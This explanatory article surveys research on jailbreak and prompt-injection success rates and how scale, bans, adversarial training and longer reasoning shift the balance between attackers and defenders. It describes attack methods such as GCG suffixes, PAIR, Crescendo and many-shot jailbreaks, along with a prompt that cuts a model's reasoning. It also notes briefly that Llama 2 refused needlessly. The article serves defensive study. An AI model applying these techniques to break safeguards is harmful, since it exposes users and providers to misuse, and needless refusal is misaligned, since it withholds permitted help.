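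Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed. According to VentureBeat, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that safeguards reduced an adaptive attacker's success rate in coding from 7.03% to 2.09% per attempt. If attempts were independent, the attacker would need about three and a half times as many for the same chance of success.

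A long run of failed attacks gives only limited reassurance. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to attack an AI assistant failed. If each attempt had a 0.05% chance of success, there would be about a 5% chance of all 6,000 failing, so the true success rate for attempts like these is probably below 0.05%. But Willison objects that someone with a more sophisticated approach could still succeed.

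### Bans, secrecy and repairs

These calculations assume that the attacker can keep trying. Suppose instead that each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability *b*. The attacker gets another try only if the attempt fails and the provider doesn't close the account, which has probability *r* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*). The chance of success within *K* attempts on one account is then

*p*(1 − *r*^*K*)/(1 − *r*).

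The table uses *p* = 1% and *K* = 100. The last column shows how many accounts the attacker needs to have at least the original 63% chance.

| Chance of a ban after each failure | Success with one account | Accounts needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 63% | 1 |
| 1% | 44% | 2 |
| 5% | 17% | 6 |
| 20% | 5% | 21 |

Each attempt is as likely to work with bans as without them, so the attacker still needs 100 attempts on average. But bans force the attacker to keep opening new accounts, so the protection depends on how hard that is.

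*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests how a provider could measure this. Testers look for jailbreaks without losing their accounts, but each ban they would have received adds time to their score. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get around the provider's identity checks. In the paper's hypothetical example, the provider also pays people who report jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on black markets when they become cheap enough for a novice, and updates its models against new jailbreaks every 24 hours.

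Bans should work best against attacks that need many queries. If a tenth of the 660,000 queries against Constitutional Classifiers had triggered a flag, and Anthropic had closed an account after every hundredth flag, the attack would have used up 660 accounts. A provider can also look for suspicious patterns across accounts, as AISI recommends. Neither measure works as well against prompt injection, because the attacker can plant an instruction on a web page, and the account that encounters it belongs to the victim.

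Secrecy can slow an attacker down, as it did with MELON and Prompt Adversarial Tuning, but every reply can reveal something about the defence. A provider can respond by changing the defence, which may force the attacker to start the search again.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the US government restricted access days later because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic restored access worldwide on 1 July, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The security company F5 reports that the model returned with a new classifier, which sends suspicious requests to the older Opus 4.8. By Anthropic's account, the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of tests but also flags some legitimate coding requests. Those tests used a known attack, so they don't show how well the classifier would work against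 an attacker who adapts to it.

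## Whether scale favours the attacker or the defender

Over time, computing gets cheaper, models get larger and context windows get longer, and both attackers and developers can use these improvements. Bengio and colleagues say many questions remain open about how to steer the offence-defence balance towards safety. Researchers need a quantitative definition of that balance to find out whether growth shifts it.

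### Measuring the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, supply such a definition for conflicts in general. Let *A* be what the attacker invests, *D* what the defender invests and *F*(*A*, *D*) the success the attacker can expect. For a chosen level of success *S*₀, the balance is

*R*(*D*) = *D* / (smallest *A* for which *F*(*A*, *D*) = *S*₀).

Suppose a developer spends $1 million on defence and an attacker then needs $10,000 to succeed half the time. The ratio of these amounts, *R*, is 100, and a higher *R* means the attack is cheaper relative to the defence. If the developer doubles the budget and the attacker then needs $15,000, *R* rises to 133, so growth has favoured the attacker even though the attack costs more than before. If the attacker instead needs $30,000, *R* falls to 67 and growth has favoured the defender.

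In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws, growth in spending favours the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high. In their example of a border wall, an invader can walk around a wall that covers half the border, so the first half gives little protection until the second is finished. Language models probably have no equivalent of the finished wall. Nobody can train a model on every possible prompt, so a developer relies on training against some attacks to protect the model from others too.

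Garfinkel and Dafoe treat the advantage of moving first as a separate matter. With language models, whoever moves second usually has the advantage, as Nasr and colleagues found, and a ratio of investments doesn't capture that advantage.

Scale can mean the size of the model, the attacker's compute, the defender's compute, or the length of the context window. A new generation of models often increases several of these at once, so only controlled experiments can separate their effects.

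### Model size and adversarial training

The most systematic experiment is by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They tested ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the tests were classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam. Even tiny models can do some of these tasks well. An attack succeeded if it made the model misclassify a text it had classified correctly, so nobody had to judge whether the attack worked. The main attack was GCG, which optimised a suffix of ten tokens separately for each text.

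Size alone did not reliably make models harder to attack. In classifying film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In classifying spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no difference. The Qwen2.5 results were similarly mixed, except in the one test that used harmful requests, where larger models resisted better at every step. The models in that test were chat models that had already received safety training, unlike the classifiers.

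More computing helped the attacker much more predictably. On most tasks, the logarithm of the odds of success rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing used, κ. This is the same as

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *B*κ^*a*,

so each doubling of the computing multiplies the odds of success by 2^*a*. An attacker with a larger budget gains steadily and doesn't have to wait for a breakthrough.

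The defence was adversarial training. In each round, the researchers attacked 200 training texts, added the results to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the original data. They strengthened the attack each round. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds, but each round took so much more computation that they needed more in total.

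Protection carried over well to a weaker attack that builds its suffix one token at a time, but less well to attacks that put the optimised text in a new place. Large models kept most of their protection when the text was near the end of the prompt but not at the very end, while the smallest ones improved slowly or not at all. No model was reliably protected when the text was at the start, although this compute-intensive test used only one random seed.

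Howe and colleagues then compared the two sides in the same unit. For each amount of computing spent on adversarial training, they estimated how much an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success on a single text. On logarithmic axes the results form a line with slope *s*, which means that

*A* is proportional to *D*^*s*.

At a slope of 1, the attack success rate stays the same when both sides double their compute. Every model studied had a slope below 1. If the slope were 0.5, for example, and the defender doubled its compute, the attacker would need only 2^0.5 = 1.41 times as much to keep the same success rate. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, *R* grows as *D*^(1−*s*), so extra adversarial training on a model of fixed size favours the attacker. The slopes were lower still when the attack differed from the one used in training.

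### Whether larger models could turn the balance

An attacker needed more computing to attack a larger model with the same amount of defence. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this continues, attacking a large enough model will take more computing than defending it.

A simple formula, which is not theirs, shows what this would require. Suppose the attacker's cost is

*A* = *c* × *N*^*g* × *D*^*s*,

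where *N* is the number of parameters and *g* measures how much size helps the defender. If a developer runs the same number of training rounds on ever larger models, *D* grows in proportion to *N*, so *A* grows as *N*^(*g*+*s*). The defender gains ground only if *g* + *s* is greater than 1. With *s* = 0.5, a model ten times as large would have to raise the attacker's cost by more than 3.2 times at the same level of defence spending.

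Some of that increase comes automatically with size and gives the defender no advantage. Every step of an attack runs the target model, so attacking a larger model takes more compute even if it is just as easy to fool. But every step of the training runs the model too. If size only increased the compute per step for both sides, *g* would be exactly 1 − *s*, and the two sides would break even. Any advantage for the defender has to come from larger models learning more from each round of training.

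There is some evidence that larger models respond better to adversarial training. They needed fewer rounds of it, and after a small amount they were harder to attack than smaller models in both the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. But Howe and colleagues also report that large and small models benefited about equally in proportion, so larger models kept any lead they started with without extending it. Before adversarial training, attacking larger Pythia models took more steps than attacking smaller ones, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number.

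The experiment also covers a short range for such a long extrapolation. The largest Pythia model went through only five rounds of adversarial training, compared with 60 for the smallest. GCG is an inefficient way to generate training attacks, so a better method might give the defender a steeper slope. But the trend describes attacks much like those in the training data, and an attacker can choose another kind. Better protection against attack text at the end of the prompt helps little if the attacker can move that text to the start.

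The comparison also weighs the developer's entire training cost against the cost of attacking a single text. A company can spread its cost over every user and every attacker, but an attacker can pick the easiest target. The slope shows which side gains as scale increases, but not which side is ahead.

### Strong and weak attackers

Most people who write jailbreaks try a request, read the reply and think of a better approach, rather than calculating gradients. Language models can now do this trial and error for them. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how success depends on the abilities of the attacking model and its target. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 targets, on 50 HarmBench requests. They first fine-tuned open-weight models on about 1,500 harmful examples so that these models wouldn't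 refuse to act as attackers. Then they ran up to four published attacks, including PAIR and Crescendo, and counted a request as broken if any of about 25 tries worked. For each pair, they kept the result of the most successful attack.

They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, as the measure of its ability. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets broke less often. What mattered was the gap between them:

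gap = ln[*a*/(1 − *a*)] − ln[*t*/(1 − *t*)],

where *a* is the attacker's score and *t* the target's. For the typical target, the log-odds of success followed the line

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

An attacker as capable as its target (a gap of 0) has a predicted success rate of 31%. The predicted rate rises to 72% at a gap of +1 and falls to 7% at a gap of −1. If the target scores 62%, attackers at those two gaps score about 82% and 38%.

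The formula has opposite implications for human and model attackers. Panfilov and colleagues represent a human attacker by a fixed score of 89.8%. The table shows their formula's results for that attacker against increasingly capable targets.

| Target's score | Gap | Predicted success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 62% | +1.69 | 89% |
| 80% | +0.79 | 64% |
| 90% | −0.02 | 30% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 11% |
| 98% | −1.72 | 2% |

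Models that attack other models also improve. If they improve as fast as their targets, the gap between their scores stays at 0 and the expected success rate stays at 31%. Targets already in use fare worse because they stay the same while attackers improve. Against a model that scores 80%, an attacker that scores 62% should succeed 9% of the time, and one that scores 90% should succeed 65% of the time. Each release of a stronger open-weight model therefore makes existing products easier to attack, and the researchers recommend retesting them each time.

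The forecast for human attackers is much less secure than the formula suggests, because it depends on how one defines the gap. The researchers also tried the plain ratio of the scores, ln(*a*/*t*), which fitted the existing data slightly better (an average R² of 0.66 against 0.64). No target can score above 100%, so by this measure a human who scores 89.8% can never fall further behind than −0.11, and human success would probably level off near the rate for equals. The researchers prefer the other definition because they expect it to distinguish better between models near the top of the scale, where they had few examples. Under that definition, however, the difference between 95% and 98%, or three questions in a hundred, counts as almost a whole unit of capability.

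A multiple-choice test score is also a poor measure of how well someone who attacks models for a living can do it. People apply what worked on one problem to the next, and they use software. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, the participants together did better than the automated search. In Panfilov and colleagues' study, attackers' success correlated more strongly with scores in subjects such as psychology than in science and engineering, so persuasion may matter more than general ability.

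Safety training can also move a model off the line. Four early Llama models, including all three sizes of Llama 2, resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the forecast. Llama 2 was known for refusing too much, so some of this robustness came with needless refusals. A better attack shifts the line in the attacker's favour. TAP, for instance, worked across wider capability gaps than the other attacks did.

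### More reasoning before the answer

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a provider can let them reason for longer as a defence against attacks. This defence uses extra compute on each request instead of once in training. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested it on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini without training the models against any of the attacks.

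The many-shot tests varied both the length of the context and the length of the model's reasoning. Each prompt contained a mathematics problem and a marked passage that the model was told to ignore. The attacker filled this passage with examples of wrong answers, such as the right answer plus one. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any given attack length, success fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some cases a little reasoning at first made the attack more successful, apparently because the model needed some computation to work out the pattern in the examples.

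With harmful requests, however, more reasoning did not clearly help against many-shot attacks, which succeeded less than 5% of the time on ordinary requests and up to 25% of the time on requests in the past tense. An adaptive attacker, a language model that could revise its wording up to 25 times, also succeeded within a few tries at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the task's ambiguity. Once the attacker removes the obvious bad intent from a question, a general answer may not break any policy, even if the automatic judge counts it as a successful attack. They are probably right about many of the replies, but real safety policies are full of the same ambiguity, and attackers will look for it.

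Reasoning improved resistance to harmful requests when the attacks were fixed in advance. With 35 known jailbreaks, the models got safer almost steadily as they reasoned longer. In another test, 40 people attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five levels of reasoning it was using. They collected 20 working prompts at each level, and the researchers tried these prompts at the other levels.

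| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average tries per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level doubled the work for the attackers, and the three levels in the middle hardly differed. Doubling the work slows a person down but hinders a program much less.

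Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. One prompt made o1-mini reason less, and an attack with 64 examples in the context then succeeded much more often than the same kind of attack without that prompt. At all but the lowest reasoning setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases, perhaps because it had got stuck in unproductive loops.

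*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on 12 open-weight models, forcing them to reason for between 100 and 16,000 tokens. The results matched OpenAI's. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions at the shortest setting and 75% at the longest, while resistance to harmful requests hardly changed.

Wu and colleagues then also counted forbidden material in the reasoning, and the effect reversed. One 14-billion-parameter model fell from about 90% robustness against injections to below 20%. The risk grows with length, as it does with repeated jailbreak attempts. If each token of visible reasoning has a 0.01% chance of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance is 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. They point out that the practical danger depends on what the attacker wants. A model that mentions an injected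 instruction while deciding to ignore it has done no harm, but one that repeats a password in its reasoning has already leaked it. Providers can hide the reasoning, but the researchers warn that attackers can sometimes extract it, and that a model which uses tools while it reasons may act before it reaches an answer.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2026) reports that reasoning helps less when attackers have gradients or can use images, which qualifies Zaremba and colleagues' more hopeful results with optimised embeddings. It argues that extra reasoning can still help in these cases, because a model may understand an unfamiliar attack through parts familiar from its training.

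### Training on short attacks to stop long ones

Longer attacks tend to be stronger, and generating long ones for adversarial training is expensive. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that a developer doesn't need to match the attacker's length. In their theory, the error under attack grows with

√*M*(test) / *M*(train),

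where *M*(test) is the length of the attacker's suffix and *M*(train) the length used in training. To keep this ratio constant, a developer has to double the training length when attackers quadruple theirs, and only multiply it by ten when attackers use suffixes a hundred times as long.

They trained five open-weight models against GCG suffixes of various lengths. Attack success rates rose and fell with the ratio, as predicted. Training on suffixes of 20 tokens reduced the success rate of suffixes up to 120 tokens long by at least 30% in every experiment. Training on shorter suffixes saves the defender computation, but with a reduction of 30%, most of the attacks that worked before would still work.

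Results on Claude 2.0 are evidence against applying the square-root rule to many-shot jailbreaking. Under the rule, and ignoring the constants that the theory leaves unspecified, training on attacks with about 54 harmful examples would be enough for a window that holds 2,900. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to ten examples and tested the supervised version on up to thirty. The square root of thirty is about 5.5, so ten should have been enough, yet each added example still made the attack stronger.

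The rule may not carry over to many-shot attacks because Fu and colleagues prove it for a very simple model and a limited attacker. The model has one layer and learns linear relationships from examples in its prompt. The attacker can shift the inputs of some examples by a limited amount but can't change the answers. In a many-shot attack, the answers cause the harm, and nothing limits how harmful they are.

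### Where the findings conflict

These studies appear to disagree about whether scale makes models safer. Howe and colleagues found no dependable benefit from size, Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable targets are safer, and Anil and colleagues found that larger models tended to learn faster from harmful examples. Safety training explains much of the difference between the first two. Panfilov and colleagues tested finished chat models, and in the one test where Howe and colleagues did the same, larger models were also safer.

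The remaining conflict may come partly from the number of examples in the test. Under the power law for many-shot attacks, with *K* = 0, a large model could start out safer but learn faster. The table compares two invented models by the negative log-likelihood of a harmful reply, where a higher value is safer.

| Harmful examples | Smaller model (*C* = 10, α = 0.5) | Larger model (*C* = 20, α = 0.7) |
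| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 32 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The larger model is safer when tested with ten examples but more vulnerable when tested with a hundred, so researchers could reach opposite conclusions depending on where they stopped.

The effect of scale probably also depends on how the attack works. A more capable model is better at recognising misleading requests, which protects it from attackers who rely on persuasion. But it is also better at picking up patterns from its context, which many-shot attacks exploit. Li and colleagues' finding that some steering vectors had stronger effects in larger Qwen models is consistent with this, because an attacker who edits activations doesn't have to persuade the model of anything.

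The results on adversarial training are compatible because they measure different things. The square-root rule, which favours the defender, is about the number of tokens in a suffix, while the slopes below 1, which favour the attacker, are about compute. Howe and colleagues kept the suffix at ten tokens and let the attacker spend longer searching. A developer could therefore keep up with attackers who use longer suffixes and still fall behind one who searches harder for short ones.

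None of these studies covers the models that people use now. The most capable target was OpenAI's o3, from 2025, and Howe and colleagues limited their texts to 1,000 tokens, so they did not measure slopes for long contexts. Many-shot attacks have low success rates on some newer models, which shows that developers have made progress, but those tests used prompts far shorter than the context windows allow. At least one recent study has measured the effect of attack compute. When Kurakin and colleagues roughly doubled the tries available to their swarm of agents, the swarm broke Gemini 4 Argon more than twice as often. Attacker and target ran on the same model, so the extra success came from the extra tries and not from a gap in ability.
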